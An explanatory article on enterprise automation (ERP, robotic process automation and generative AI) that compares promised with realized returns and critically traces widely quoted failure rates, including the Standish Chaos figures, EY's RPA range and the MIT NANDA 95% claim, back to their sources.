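# Realized versus promised returns in enterprise automation projects

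## What these projects are and how their returns are counted

Enterprise automation is the use of software to take over or speed up routine administrative work in a company or public body, such as paying invoices, ordering stock, copying figures between systems or drafting letters. Large organizations have bought it in three waves: enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems from the 1990s, robotic process automation (RPA) in the 2010s, and generative AI since about 2023. The deployer is the organization that buys and uses the system, and the vendor is the company that sells it. The promised return is the gain that either of them forecasts before the purchase. The realized return is the deployer's measured gain once the system is in use, net of all costs.

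An ERP system is a single software system that runs a company's finance, purchasing, stock, production and staff records on shared data. When a salesperson enters an order, the system can change the production plan, update the stock figures and issue the invoice without anyone retyping anything. *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning* (Hitt, Wu and Zhou, 2002) put the total cost of a typical installation at about $15 million. SAP, then the dominant vendor among large firms, charged for licences by the number of simultaneous users. But about 60% of project cost went on setup, installation and customization, typically done by outside consultants. Installation took one to three years, 21 months on average, and benefits took an average of 31 months to begin. A system's go-live is the date it enters everyday use.

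Smaller buyers now pay much less and wait less. The 131 respondents to Panorama Consulting Group's *The 2024 ERP Report* (2024) had a median revenue of about $200 million, a median project cost of $450,000 and a median timeline of 15.5 months. A year later, the average timeline was down to nine months, according to Panorama's *Independent Report Examines ERP Implementation Outcomes*, perhaps because more buyers rented software hosted by the vendor. Very large projects remain slow. The UK government reset its plan for shared ERP systems in March 2021, and the National Audit Office's *Update on government shared services* (2026) shows departments due to join between July 2026 and March 2029. Synergy, the largest of the five groups of departments ("clusters"), expects to invest £746 million for 250,000 users, about £3,000 each. Matrix, a smaller cluster, expects to invest £314 million for 41,000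 users, about £7,700 each. These figures exclude running costs after go-live.

Robotic process automation (RPA) uses software "bots" that follow fixed rules to click, copy and type in existing programs as a clerk would. A bot works through the screens of systems the buyer already has, so they don't need replacing. Bots are usually quicker and cheaper to put in place than traditional software, according to the GSA Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026), a follow-up to an audit of bots at the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles property and purchasing for the US government. The buyer pays for licences, developers to build each bot, machines to run it, and repairs. The HUD Office of Inspector General's *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023) describes a slow programme at the US Department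 of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). It began in October 2018 and put its first bot to work in February 2020. One bot, which emailed reminders about overdue security training, took more than 18 months to build and cost at least $489,885 in contractors' fees. When HUD let its $1.2 million-a-year contract lapse in March 2022, its own staff could neither build new bots nor properly maintain the old ones.

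Generative AI tools produce text, code or images in response to a written request. The office versions draft emails, summarize meetings and answer questions about a company's own documents, and newer "agents" carry out tasks of several steps. Microsoft 365 Copilot, one of the best known, costs $30 per user per month on its own or comes in a $99 bundle, according to Redress Compliance's *The Copilot Investment Case*. In a study commissioned by Microsoft, the research and consulting firm Forrester (2025) modelled a company with 25,000 employees that spends $17.1 million on Copilot over three years. Licences take about a third of that, training about 40%, and integration, data clean-up and support the rest. In the model, each new user gets ten hours of formal training, and every user spends another six hours a year learning on their own. Organizations often start with a pilot, or proof of concept,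 a small trial they run before deciding on everyday use. A pilot can start quickly, but wide use takes longer. In Forrester's model, only 12% of employees have a licence in the first year and 40% in the third.

### The business case

To get money for a project, managers write a business case, a document in which they set the expected costs against the expected benefits over a stated number of years. The figure that readers tend to remember is the return on investment (ROI):

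ROI = (benefits − costs) / costs

A project with a 0% return has earned back what it cost, and one with a 100% return has earned back twice its cost. The payback period is the time until cumulative benefits cover cumulative costs. If a project has an upfront cost followed by a steady net benefit, its payback period in months is the upfront cost divided by the monthly net benefit.

In Forrester's model, the company spends $1.87 million before anyone uses the tool, then gains a net $2.37 million in the first year, or about $197,000 a month. Payback therefore takes nine and a half months, which Forrester reports as ten. Over three years, the benefits come to $36.8 million and the costs to $17.1 million. The difference, $19.7 million, is the net present value, and dividing it by the costs gives a return of 116%. To calculate present value, Forrester discounts at 10% a year, so a dollar that arrives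 at the end of year three counts as 75 cents.

Some promised returns are stated before costs are subtracted. The Cabinet Office, which leads the UK's shared ERP plan, has advertised £4.3 billion of benefits over 15 years. It later acknowledged, as Computer Weekly reported, that this figure "does not account for costs". The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, gives the expected net benefit as £1.0 billion, roughly the sum of the net present values of four clusters (£582 million, £204 million, £185 million and £19 million). The fifth cluster, Defence, had not settled its figures. The net benefit also depends on which departments take part. Planners for the Matrix cluster calculated that their £185 million would fall to £109 million if two departments that already own modern systems stayed out. One of the two, the Treasury, disputed the calculation and put the benefits significantly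 lower.

### What an hour saved is worth

RPA and generative AI projects mainly promise to save staff time. Converting that time into money relies on an easily missed assumption about what a saved hour is worth. Suppose a tool saves each of 1,000 staff 30 minutes a day over 220 working days, or 110,000 hours a year. At $50 an hour, that time is valued at $5.5 million. Suppose the tool costs $960,000 a year, with $360,000 for licences at $30 per person a month and $600,000 for integration, training and support. The promised return is then (5.5 − 0.96) / 0.96, or 473%.

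The employer, however, pays the same wages as before. The half hour becomes money only if staff turn it into extra output that the organization values, or if the organization spends less on overtime, temporary workers or new hires. If only 10% of the freed time goes that way, the benefit is $550,000 and the return is minus 43%. With *r* for the share of freed time that becomes output or lower spending, the sum is:

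ROI = (*r* × 5.5 / 0.96) − 1

The project breaks even when *r* is 0.96 / 5.5, or 17.5%, which is a little over five of each person's thirty minutes. Forrester calls this share the "productivity recapture rate" and sets it at 50%, a standard value in its method that did not come from the interviews or the survey. At 50%, the example returns 186%. The outcome can therefore range from a heavy loss to nearly triple the money, depending on a rate that few deployers have measured.

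The break-even share is cost divided by the full value of the hours saved, so a tool that costs more than those hours are worth loses money however well staff use the time. HUD paid contractors at least $408,238 for a bot that reassigns employees' roles in an IT system, and expected it to save 316 hours a year. At $50 an hour, five years of those savings are worth $79,000. The return is minus 81% even if staff put every freed minute to work.

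The 30-minute figure may also be wrong. If it comes from asking users, it is a perceived gain rather than one measured through timed work, output counts, financial accounts or a comparison group.

### Four meanings of failure

People who quote headline failure rates may mean different things by "failure", so a project with a poor return has not necessarily failed in the sense a rate implies. They may mean that the deployer cancelled the project for good, before or after go-live (abandonment); that it came in late or over budget; that staff use the system but part of the promised gain never arrived (a benefits shortfall); or that the system is finished and nobody uses it.

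A project can finish late and still pay off well, or finish on time and go unused. Whether it counts as late or over budget also depends on which plan it is measured against. The Scottish Government's *Shared services programme* closure report gives the estimated cost of the first phase as £22.4 million to £26 million in April 2022 and £46 million to £52 million in September 2023, after officials reset the baseline. A bill of £50 million is on budget against the later estimate but far over the earlier one.

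In 1987 Kalle Lyytinen and Rudy Hirschheim distinguished four kinds of failure: systems that miss their design objectives, projects that deliver nothing or run over time or budget, systems that users avoid or dislike, and systems that disappoint some group with a stake in them. *Beyond the One-Dimensional Construct of Failure* (Saxena, Dempsey and McDonagh, 2016) used such distinctions to examine the failure rates that writers on ERP repeat. Figures published in 2000 and attributed to the Standish Group, a US research firm, had 10% of ERP projects finishing on time and on budget, 55% finishing late or over budget, and 35% cancelled. The failure rate is 35% if only cancelled projects count as failures, and 90% if late and over-budget projects count too. Neither rate includes projects that finished on time and on budget but produced no benefit.

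HUD's bots allow a fuller count because the HUD Office of Inspector General followed up on each one with the office that was supposed to use it. HUD had listed 14 bots as in production in March 2022, but two were parts of other bots, which leaves 12.

| Meaning of failure | HUD bots | Share of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned | 2 | 17% |
| Late or over budget | Unknown: HUD kept no project budgets or schedules | – |
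| In use, but short of the promised hours | 3 | 25% |
| Finished, but not used | 3 | 25% |
| Any of the three that can be counted | 8 | 67% |

HUD also gave up on at least nine bots before finishing them. Counting those nine raises the abandonment rate from 2 in 12 to 11 in 21, or 52%. The shortfall is largest when measured in hours instead of bots. HUD had claimed savings of 13,644 hours a year, but the seven bots in use saved about 1,015, 93% less than claimed. Much of the gap came from one bot that was meant to save 9,100 hours by summarizing financial records for an audit. It took about three years to build, and by then staff had done the work by hand.

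When returns are counted also matters, most of all for ERP. Companies have reported a dip in performance just after go-live, and Saxena and colleagues note that most of them eventually recovered. A survey taken in the first months will count some projects as failures that a survey two years later would not.

### Who measures, and against what

HUD's technology office and its inspector general reached totals for the same bots that differ by a factor of 13. The technology office had relied on early estimates and never checked them. Evidence is more trustworthy when the measurer doesn't stand to gain from a good result, and when there is a comparison group of similar workers or firms without the system, whose results indicate what would have happened anyway. On those two tests, the main kinds of evidence rank roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest.

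1. Controlled trials by outside researchers, who give a tool to some workers at random and compare them with the rest. A trial that a vendor runs on its own product keeps the comparison group but loses the independence, and ranks lower.
2. Studies of company accounts or payroll records that set adopters beside non-adopters. Hitt and colleagues did this with about 350 firms that had installed SAP's software. Nobody assigned the software at random, so the adopters may have been better-run firms to begin with. Independence is also a matter of degree here: SAP's sales records supplied the adoption data, and one of the three researchers was their university's liaison with SAP.
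3. Public audits. Auditors have no stake in the product and can demand the records, but they rarely have a comparison group. The inspector general's 1,015 hours still came from the estimates of HUD staff.
4. Surveys by consultancies and research firms. Respondents grade their own projects, and the firm that asks may sell related services, as Panorama does.
5. Studies that vendors pay for, and deployers' own announcements. Microsoft supplied the names of the customers whom Forrester interviewed, although Forrester kept editorial control and used a double-blind survey alongside the interviews.

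GSA's bots show how much the third and fifth kinds can differ. The agency reported that its bots freed more than 240,000 work hours a year, and its programme manager told GovernmentCIO Media & Research that 75 automations were averaging about 3,400 hours each. In November 2023 the GSA Office of Inspector General found that the agency lacked evidence for the savings. The bots may have saved a lot of time, but GSA had no auditable measure of it and had not tracked what each bot cost to build. By June 2026 its finance office had taken the corrective steps the auditors requested.

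Calculating a realized return requires both the project's cost and its measured benefit, and even a highly ranked study may lack one of them. Researchers running a trial can time tasks precisely without seeing what the deployer paid for integration and training, while auditors may know the exact cost but have no comparison group for the users.

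## Where the failure rates for enterprise software and software robots come from

Writers on ERP often cite project failure rates between 50% and 90%. Saxena and colleagues traced these percentages to their first appearance in print, and nearly all date from 1994 to 2002. One was a single person's estimate. Others came from a magazine article that named no report, from about a hundred interviews, and from a survey in which most of the companies had no ERP system. The people who produced them also meant different things by failure.

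### The ERP percentages

The 90% figure goes back to a 1998 article in *Fortune*, in which Jim Johnson, then chairman of the Standish Group, estimated that at least 90% of ERP implementations "end up late or over budget". The article also mentioned a 1996 Standish study of how the risk of failure rises with a project's cost, but the 90% was Johnson's personal estimate. His estimate covered only lateness and overspending, so it would include a system that went live two months late and then ran well for 20 years.

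The split of 10%, 55% and 35% described earlier comes from a 2000 article in *Sun Server* magazine. The split gives a 90% failure rate if late projects count as failures. The author credited the Standish Group but named no report or year, so readers can't check how many projects the split covers or who described them.

The 67% figure comes from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which interviewed more than 100 North American executives who had run ERP projects between 1996 and 1999 and published the results in 2000. A third rated their project "positive" or "strong positive". That was a high bar, because these executives said the project had met its objectives, schedule and budget, made a tangible financial difference, and created enough value to justify the effort. The other 67% included everyone who was neutral. BCG described many of the projects in this group as problematic, and some of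 the executives had cancelled theirs after spending heavily, but it did not call all 67% failures.

The 51% figure comes from a 2001 survey by Robbins-Gioia, a project management firm, and is the share of respondents who considered their ERP project unsuccessful. Only 36% of the companies surveyed had an ERP system or were installing one, so if the 51% refers to that group, it amounts to about 18% of all the companies surveyed. Two other ranges, 50–75% and 40–60%, come from an article and a book and were guesses, as far as Saxena and colleagues could tell.

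The age of the figures is also a problem. ERP software was still maturing in the late 1990s, and many companies were rushing to install it before 2000 because older programs that stored years as two digits might have read 2000 as 1900. Saxena and colleagues think these conditions may have made failure rates unusually high. They offer three reasons why the numbers have lasted. Academics mostly use a failure rate to introduce a paper about something else and seldom check it. The industry reports behind the numbers are expensive. Finally, they suggest that academics, consultants and managers have all got used to the story, in an "unconscious collusion", a phrase borrowed from research on organizational change.

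### How the Standish Group sorts projects

Several of the ERP figures lead back to the Standish Group, and so do most statements about the failure of IT projects in general. The Standish Group's first *Chaos Report*, of 1994, covered American software projects of every kind. Standish sorted them into three groups:

- **Successful** (16%): on time and on budget, with all the features first specified.
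- **Challenged** (53%): finished and in use, but late, over budget and short of features.
- **Cancelled** (31%): stopped before completion. Standish later called this group "failed" and added systems that were finished but never used.

Adding the last two groups together gives a failure rate of 84%. In *Jim Johnson of the Standish Group* (2006), an interview with Hartmann, Johnson called this misleading because it lumps projects that could be of value in with projects that have none. He said a project that overruns by $1 million might still deliver more value than one that keeps to its budget. The choice of what to count greatly affects the rate. Two academics writing in 2007 took a failure rate of 70% from Standish's 2004 report, while Johnson gave the rate of outright failure as 18%.

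The Standish Group has also changed its definition of success. Its *CHAOS Report 2015* replaced the test of whether a project delivered the planned features with whether customers were satisfied. This lowered the share of 2015 projects counted as successful from 36% to 29%, because some had delivered the planned features but left customers unhappy. The share that failed was 19% under both definitions.

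The 2015 edition also covers purchased software, the Standish category closest to ERP. Of the projects that installed a purchased application without modifying it, 57% were successful, 28% were challenged and 15% failed. Where the buyer modified the software, the figures were 42%, 37% and 21%. These results are much better than the 90% and 67% failure rates that people quote for ERP, though the category includes many applications far simpler than an ERP system. Across all types of project, Standish counted 7% of small projects as failed, compared with 43% of the largest. The failure rate for companies that replace their finance, stock and payroll systems at once is probably closer to 43%.

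Standish also has something to sell. In the same report, it wrote that most large, complex, multi-year projects are unnecessary and advertised a service for breaking them into small ones.

### Doubts about the Chaos figures

The best-known number in the 1994 report, apart from the 31%, was a cost overrun of 189%. In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?* (2006), Jørgensen and Moløkken found three incompatible descriptions of this number in Standish's own publications. In one, challenged projects overran their estimates by 189%. In another, 189% was the average overrun of challenged and cancelled projects together. In the third, challenged projects cost 189% of their estimates, which is an overrun of 89%. A project with a budget of $1 million would cost $2.89 million under the first description and $1.89 million under the third.

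Jørgensen and Moløkken recalculated the average from Standish's own breakdown of overruns and got close to 89%. That is still far above the average of 33% or 34% in three surveys between 1984 and 1992, two American and one Canadian. Those surveys included successful projects and the Chaos figure did not, but this explains only part of the gap. Including the 16% of projects that succeeded, with no overrun, lowers the average only from 89% to about 68%.

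Jørgensen and Moløkken then asked Standish how it had chosen its projects and defined an overrun. Standish replied that explaining its method would be like giving away its business for free, and it did not answer the question about overruns. The researchers could therefore only suggest possible explanations for the 189% figure. One is that Standish had no category for projects that came in under budget and may have counted them as zero. Another is that the sample was skewed. In a later edition, Standish wrote that in 1994 it had contacted a random sample of top IT executives, "asking them to share failure stories". If the survey worked that way, it suffers from selection bias, meaning that the cases studied differ systematically from those left out. Jørgensen and Moløkken say they have not proved the figure wrong, but they argue that nobody should rely on it until Standish publishes its definitions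 and method.

People have relied on the 189% figure for the industry's average cost overrun. Jørgensen and Moløkken describe a project that cost 146% more than its estimate, and a report that excused the overrun because it was below that average.

Overruns were much lower in later Chaos surveys, at 142% in 1996, 69% in 1998, 45% in 2000 and 43% in 2002. The last two figures are roughly in line with other surveys after allowing for differences in measurement. It is hard to believe that the industry improved enough to cut overruns from 142% to 69% in two years, and the drop may instead mean that Standish's sample was becoming more representative. Johnson and his colleagues were worried too, and according to InfoQ, a software news site, they held back the 1996 survey while they looked into why cancellations had risen from 31% to 40% as overruns fell.

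In the interview with Hartmann, Johnson defended the method, saying it had "always been public". He said that the 1994 survey was a broad mass mailing and that Standish does not ask for failed projects. By his account, Standish surveys companies and government bodies but not software vendors or consultants, pays respondents so that the answers don't come only from people who want to influence the result, and telephones to check answers that look wrong. These precautions are sensible, but Johnson also described the 1994 sample as "perhaps somewhat random because of the low response level". A low response doesn't make a sample random, because the few who reply may be the ones with a bad project on their minds. Johnson's account also conflicts with Standish's published description of asking for failure stories, and with the refusal that Jørgensen and Moløkken received.

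Eveleens and Verhoef, in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010), raised a different objection, which would apply even to a perfect sample. Standish measures a project against its own estimate, so the success rate depends on how the organization makes estimates. Suppose a company budgets $1 million for each of ten projects, and five come in at $0.9 million and five at $1.1 million. Its estimates are very good, but half its projects are over budget. A second company runs ten identical projects but budgets $1.5 million for each. It spends the same $10 million and has a success rate of 100%, though it has tied up $5 million that it could have used elsewhere and may have turned down good projects that looked too expensive. Setting later deadlines or promising fewer features can raise the success rate in the same way.

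Eveleens and Verhoef argue that managers who follow Standish's definitions will therefore get worse at estimating. They also argue that an industry-wide success rate is meaningless because it averages organizations that pad their estimates with organizations that understate them, in unknown proportions. They applied Standish's definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 real projects, worth hundreds of millions of euros, and the resulting figures did not reflect what had happened in the organizations that ran them. Johnson accepts that padding occurs and calls it "sandbagging." He told Hartmann that Standish has to watch for it but didn't explain how Standish corrects for it.

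Researchers still use the Chaos figures. *Assessing IT Project Success*, by Varajão and Trigo, gives the 2020 results as 31% successful, 50% challenged and 19% failed, and Arcidiacono (2026) relies on Standish numbers to ask why IT projects keep failing at much the same rate. The failed share is fairly stable, at 17% to 22% in the figures for 2011 to 2015 and 19% in 2020, but this could be because the same method produced the figures each time.

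Varajão and Trigo found the opposite in their own survey. They asked 193 project managers to rate their last completed project on a seven-point scale, and 90% chose a score above the midpoint. This result is biased in the other direction, toward success, because the managers worked for the vendors and were rating their own work, and because asking about completed projects leaves out every project that a client cancelled. Only about 18% of the projects involved packaged software, the category that includes ERP.

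### Panorama's yearly surveys

Panorama, the consultancy whose 2024 survey supplied the typical costs and timelines given earlier, is the most regular source of figures on ERP itself. Its *2015 ERP Report*, published when the firm was called Panorama Consulting Solutions, has five years of results.

| Year | Over budget | Late | Half or less of expected benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 74% | 61% | 48% |
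| 2011 | 56% | 54% | 48% |
| 2012 | 53% | 61% | 60% |
| 2013 | 54% | 72% | 66% |
| 2014 | 55% | 75% | 41% |
| Average | 58% | 65% | 53% |

The averages are simple means of the yearly figures. Without 2010, the 58% average would be between 54% and 55%. The figures in the benefits column vary widely, falling from 66% in 2013 to 41% in 2014. Panorama attributes such changes partly to who responded, and the share of manufacturers among respondents rose from 27% to 43% between those two years.

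The 41% probably also understates the shortfall, because Panorama's text gives it as a share of only the 81% of respondents who had gained some measurable benefit. Another 16% had gained none. Including them, about 49% of all respondents received less than half of what they had expected, which is much closer to the figures for the other years.

The 2015 report draws on 562 respondents, some reached through Panorama's website and the rest through another research firm, Mint Jutras. Only 47% of their organizations were installing a new system or had finished doing so. Another 22% were still choosing software, so they had no result to report from that project. People who visit an ERP consultancy's website may well have a troubled ERP project, so the website sample probably leans towards bad experiences.

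Panorama sells help with choosing and installing ERP systems, rescues troubled projects, and provides expert witnesses for lawsuits over them. After each survey it advises hiring such help. In 2015 it called third-party guidance "essential", and when it released its 2026 report it used the same word for working with an independent ERP consultant. The numbers may still be right, and a firm that wanted only to frighten buyers would be unlikely to have published the more recent ones, which are much milder.

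In the 2024 edition, 32.8% of organizations were over budget and 31.3% were late, according to Accounting Today's *A third of enterprise software projects hit time, cost overruns*. The 2025 edition covered 172 companies, most of them large multinationals, according to Wright's *ERP buyers prioritising immediate, tangible value* (2025). The latest edition came out on March 4, 2026. Panorama Consulting Group announced that "more than a quarter" of organizations had exceeded their budgets, most often because they needed additional technology.

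The share of projects over budget appears to have halved since the early 2010s. Some of that decline may be real, because the share of respondents renting software hosted by the vendor rose from a third in 2014 to just over half in the 2023 edition, which should make projects smaller and more predictable. But the samples have also changed. The 2024 edition of Panorama Consulting Group's survey had only 131 respondents, and 96.9% of them had been using at least part of their system for a year or more, so it could include almost no abandoned projects. Panorama also now asks whether each kind of benefit arrived to the extent expected, and in every category well over half of those who had expected it said yes. These results can't be compared with the earlier 53%, which came from a question about the share of all expected benefits.

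Older and unsourced figures still circulate alongside the new ones. In August 2026, the IT services firm Impact wrote in *Enterprise Resource Planning (ERP) Stats and Facts* that 64% of ERP projects run over budget. It gave no source for this figure, though it cited Panorama's 2026 report a few lines later. In the same article, Impact warns that several commonly cited failure rates don't trace back to a real source.

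### The 30 to 50% figure for software robots

The most commonly cited failure rate for RPA is a range from *Get ready for robots*, a 2016 paper that the accounting and consulting firm EY published for prospective clients. EY wrote that it had seen "as many as 30 to 50% of initial RPA projects fail". It did not give the number of projects, the period or a definition of failure, and in the web version it described the paper as based on "our practical experience".

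EY wrote in the same paragraph that companies often called it in after their first attempt at RPA had failed, so it would have seen more failed projects than an ordinary buyer. EY was also promoting its own services. In the paper, it cited potential savings of 25% to 40% or more on existing manual work and a return in less than a year, and it attributed the failures to avoidable mistakes, not the technology.

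Those mistakes suggest that EY may have been using the word loosely. Three of them, an over-engineered project method, poorly trained staff and an attempt to automate too much of a task, could together turn a job of two to four weeks into one of 10 to 15 weeks and give senior managers a reason to withdraw support. Such delays may lead a company to abandon the project. Another mistake was to automate a task without reorganizing the staff who had done it. The bot then works as intended, but the staff "drift off" into other work, such as giving customers better service, and the planned savings never appear.

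By November 2019, EY was presenting the range as a research finding. In a notice titled *Five design principles to help build confidence in robotic process automation implementations*, it wrote that "an EY study reveals" a failure rate of 30% to 50% for initial RPA projects, but it described no study. It also dropped the words "as many as", which made an upper limit based on EY's impressions look like a measured range.

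EY's range could still be about right. HUD's 12 bots had a failure rate of 67% on the broadest count, well above that range, and 17% if only abandonment counts as failure, well below it. Either way, one agency's record is weak evidence about bots elsewhere.

### Which figures hold up

The claim that most software projects overrun has the best support. Moløkken and Jørgensen, in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (2003), pooled surveys by several groups of researchers and found that 60–80% of projects exceeded their planned effort or schedule, with average overruns of 30–40%. These surveys are old and cover software in general. Panorama gathered its data quite differently, but its figures for 2010 to 2014 are close to that range, with 58% of projects over budget and 65% late. For the newer, rented systems, it is possible that a third or fewer of projects run over budget, but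 the evidence comes from small samples of projects that survived. All these surveys are little use for judging rare catastrophic overruns, which requires records of actual project costs.

The evidence on abandonment is thinner. Standish's figure of 15% to 21% for purchased software is the most plausible, but Standish has not disclosed its method, and the rate for very large systems is probably higher. Panorama's surveys suggest that in the early 2010s about half of deployers got less than half of the benefits they had expected. This figure is the most relevant to realized returns, but it is based entirely on respondents' impressions. The 90%, 67% and 51% figures are not reliable failure rates for ERP projects, and neither is the 30 to 50% figure for bots.

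Saxena and colleagues began their review by asking why the ERP market kept growing, to an estimated $24.5 billion in 2012, if between half and nine-tenths of projects fail. Much of this growth makes sense if failure means lateness or overspending, since buyers can forgive both. In Panorama's 2014 data, 75% of projects were late, yet 58% of respondents called their project a success, only 21% called it a failure, and 69% would have chosen the same software again. If the lateness and success figures describe the same respondents, at least 33% of them had a late project that they considered successful.

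Growing sales are weaker evidence of success than they seem. In Panorama's 2014 survey, a third of the organizations that installed ERP software were replacing an outdated ERP system. These replacements add to sales whether or not the old system paid for itself.

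## Surveys of generative AI projects

The often-repeated 95% failure rate for generative AI comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a July 2025 report by four people connected with Project NANDA. The project grew out of the MIT Media Lab and develops ways for AI agents to find one another and work together online. Challapally, Pease and colleagues wrote that companies had put $30 billion to $40 billion into generative AI and that "95% of organizations are getting zero return". Between January and June 2025, they interviewed people from 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

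The 95% figure became famous on August 18, when Estrada (2025) reported in *Fortune*, in *MIT report*, that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Three days later Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, wrote in the same magazine that the study had driven many technology shares sharply lower. The headlines applied the figure to pilots, whereas Challapally and colleagues had written about organizations.

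### Recomputing the 95%

Challapally and colleagues estimated how far organizations had got with two kinds of tool. General chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Copilot, can help with almost any office task. Task-specific tools, which companies build or buy, do one job, such as analysing contracts. The top three rows below are the published estimates, as shares of all organizations, and the bottom two are ratios of those estimates.

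| | Task-specific tools | General chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 60% | 80% |
| Ran a pilot | 20% | 50% |
| Implemented them successfully | 5% | 40% |
| Successes as a share of those that investigated | 8% | 50% |
| Successes as a share of those that ran a pilot | 25% | 80% |

The 95% covers every organization that did not succeed with a task-specific tool, including the 40% that never looked into one and another 40% that looked but didn't run a pilot. Only 15% of organizations ran a pilot without success. Of those that ran a pilot, 25% succeeded.

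Even the 25% is a share of organizations, not of pilots, so a company that ran ten pilots and kept one counts as a success. The interviewers asked how many pilots each organization had launched since January 2024 and how many it now ran at scale, which would have given a rate per pilot, but the report doesn't include these counts. It nevertheless applies the same 5% to organizations, "integrated AI pilots" and custom tools, as if the three were interchangeable.

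The percentages probably come from very few organizations. The report notes that sample sizes varied by category but doesn't give them. If the base is the 52 interviews, then about ten organizations ran a pilot and two or three succeeded. By the standard calculation for small samples, three successes out of ten would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 65%, which rules out little except that nearly all pilots fail or nearly all succeed. An essay critical of the report, *How 95 escaped into world and why so* (2026), gives a narrower range of 10% to 40%, but its author got that range by asking several AI models.

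### What counted as a success

A task-specific tool counted as a success if users or executives said it had caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A tool that paid for itself with a modest gain would fail that test, so the 95% can't all have had zero return. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, made this point in a LinkedIn post quoted in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025). He had read the MIT NANDA report several times and still couldn't see where the 95% came from.

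The study also judged chatbots more strictly than other tools. It set aside the 40% of organizations that had deployed chatbots because chatbots mainly improve individual productivity, not profit, yet it counted a task-specific tool as a success if it raised productivity. The headline figure also excluded any benefit from personal AI tools, which workers at more than 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used for their jobs.

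According to the appendix, Challapally and colleagues measured the return six months after the pilot, which made success harder still. Elsewhere they reported that companies with over $100 million in revenue took nine months or longer to get from pilot to full implementation. A large company on that schedule would still have been installing the tool when its return was measured. The fieldwork closed in June 2025, so pilots that ended in 2025 could not have reached the six-month mark, and Challapally and colleagues did not explain how they treated those cases. Hitt and colleagues reported that ERP benefits took an average of 31 months to begin, so most ERP systems would have failed the same test. Challapally and colleagues acknowledged that six months might be too short and might understate success.

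The report also states that external partnerships reached deployment about 67% of the time and internal builds about 33%, which is hard to reconcile with its headline finding. If those are success rates, at least a third of attempts reached deployment, yet the report says only 5% of custom tools reach production. Deployment may have been a looser standard than success. But the table with nearly the same figures, 66% and 33%, labels them as percentages of deployments. That would mean two-thirds of the tools in use came from outside partners, which doesn't show how often either approach works.

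### The authors' interest in the answer

According to the report, the failures occur because most AI tools don't remember, learn or adapt. It recommends agents that do, and names NANDA among the frameworks that it says will decide which vendors succeed. It also urges companies to buy instead of build, and to hurry, because it expects buyers to lock in their suppliers within about 18 months.

All four authors had a stake in AI agents. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes them as an MIT professor and a postdoctoral researcher working on agent frameworks, a Microsoft product manager working on agents, and the founder of a start-up that develops them. The report has a disclaimer that its views are the authors' own but, as Wiblin points out, no statement about conflicts of interest. Raynovich, who runs the technology research firm Futuriom, suspected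 that the report was a marketing exercise. The authors' interests don't make their findings wrong, and the executives who complained about forgetful software may have been right, but the arithmetic needed checking before anyone sold shares because of it.

The report was difficult to check. Readers had to fill in a form to get it, and *Fortune* gave the sample as 150 interviews and 350 employees, two to three times the numbers in the report itself. The larger numbers still circulate, for example in *AI Failure Pattern Library*, a self-published collection of AI statistics. The MIT name was probably a large part of why people believed the report. *How 95 escaped into world and why so* reports a December 2025 reply from MIT's head of media relations, who said that MIT investigators had been involved but that the work was unpublished and had not been peer reviewed.

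Some critics of the report also overreached. Wiblin concludes that a quarter of custom AI applications quickly turn a profit, but the report counted organizations, not applications, and it counted a productivity gain as success. Raynovich cites a database of more than 130 companies that report gains from AI as evidence that 95% can't be failing, but admits that the database favours successes, so it can't establish a failure rate.

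### How many projects companies drop

451 Research, the research arm of the financial data company S&P Global, surveys mid-level and senior staff in IT and other departments in North America and Europe about how many AI projects their companies abandon. According to S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025), the share of companies that abandoned most of their AI projects before production rose from 17% to 42%, and the average company scrapped 46% of its proofs of concept.

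These figures are older than they look because S&P names each survey after the following year. The 17% comes from 1,001 people who answered between November 14 and December 14, 2023, and the 42% from 1,006 who answered between October 21 and November 25, 2024. 451 Research's *Generative AI experiences rapid adoption, but with mixed outcomes* (2025) presented the later survey in January 2025, and S&P's website dates the fuller report to October. CIO Dive (2025) wrote that more companies had reported failures "this year" than in 2024, though everyone had answered before 2025.

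S&P asked respondents what percentage of their organization's AI projects in proof of concept are abandoned before production, to the best of their knowledge. The question covered AI of every kind, including older rules-based and pattern-recognition systems. S&P then counted the companies that gave a figure above half. A small change in abandonment rates can cause a large change in that count. If 100 companies each scrapped 45% of their projects one year and 55% the next, the share abandoning most of their projects would go from zero to 100%, while the average would rise by only ten points. S&P gave the average for late 2024, 46%, but not for late 2023, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 17% to 42% in the share of companies abandoning most of their projects is due to this effect. The 46% average also weights every company equally, whether it ran two pilots or 200.

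The rise is too large to be sampling noise, since S&P puts the margin of error at three points either way. S&P attributes the rise to haste, as the share of organizations with generative AI in everyday use went from 41% to 60% between the two surveys, faster than they had planned. An IT worker at a manufacturer told S&P that the team kept slowing down executives' AI plans because it saw little advantage in them over a free product like ChatGPT. But dropping a pilot isn't necessarily a failure, since a company that tries 20 ideas and keeps ten may do better than one that tries two and keeps both.

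Most of the same companies were fairly positive about the projects they kept. Among those that used generative AI, 76% reported some benefit to revenue growth and 74% to cost control, down from 81% and 79% a year before. Strong benefits were rarer. About 46% of companies had seen no strong positive effect on any of seven goals, and 19% had seen strong positive effects on most of them.

S&P probably conducted its next survey, of 1,007 people, in late 2025, judging by the 2026 in its title and S&P's usual practice. *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (De Lima, Johnston and Malin, 2026) reports that 37% of the AI projects launched in the previous year were live and delivering value. An article on energy companies by S&P Global (2026) adds that organizations had terminated 26% on average. If no project falls in both groups, about 37% were still undecided, and 59% of the decided ones had succeeded.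 The 26% is not directly comparable with the earlier survey's 46% abandonment figure, because the earlier question was about pilots that never reached production, while the later one covered all of a year's projects, including those too new to have been dropped.

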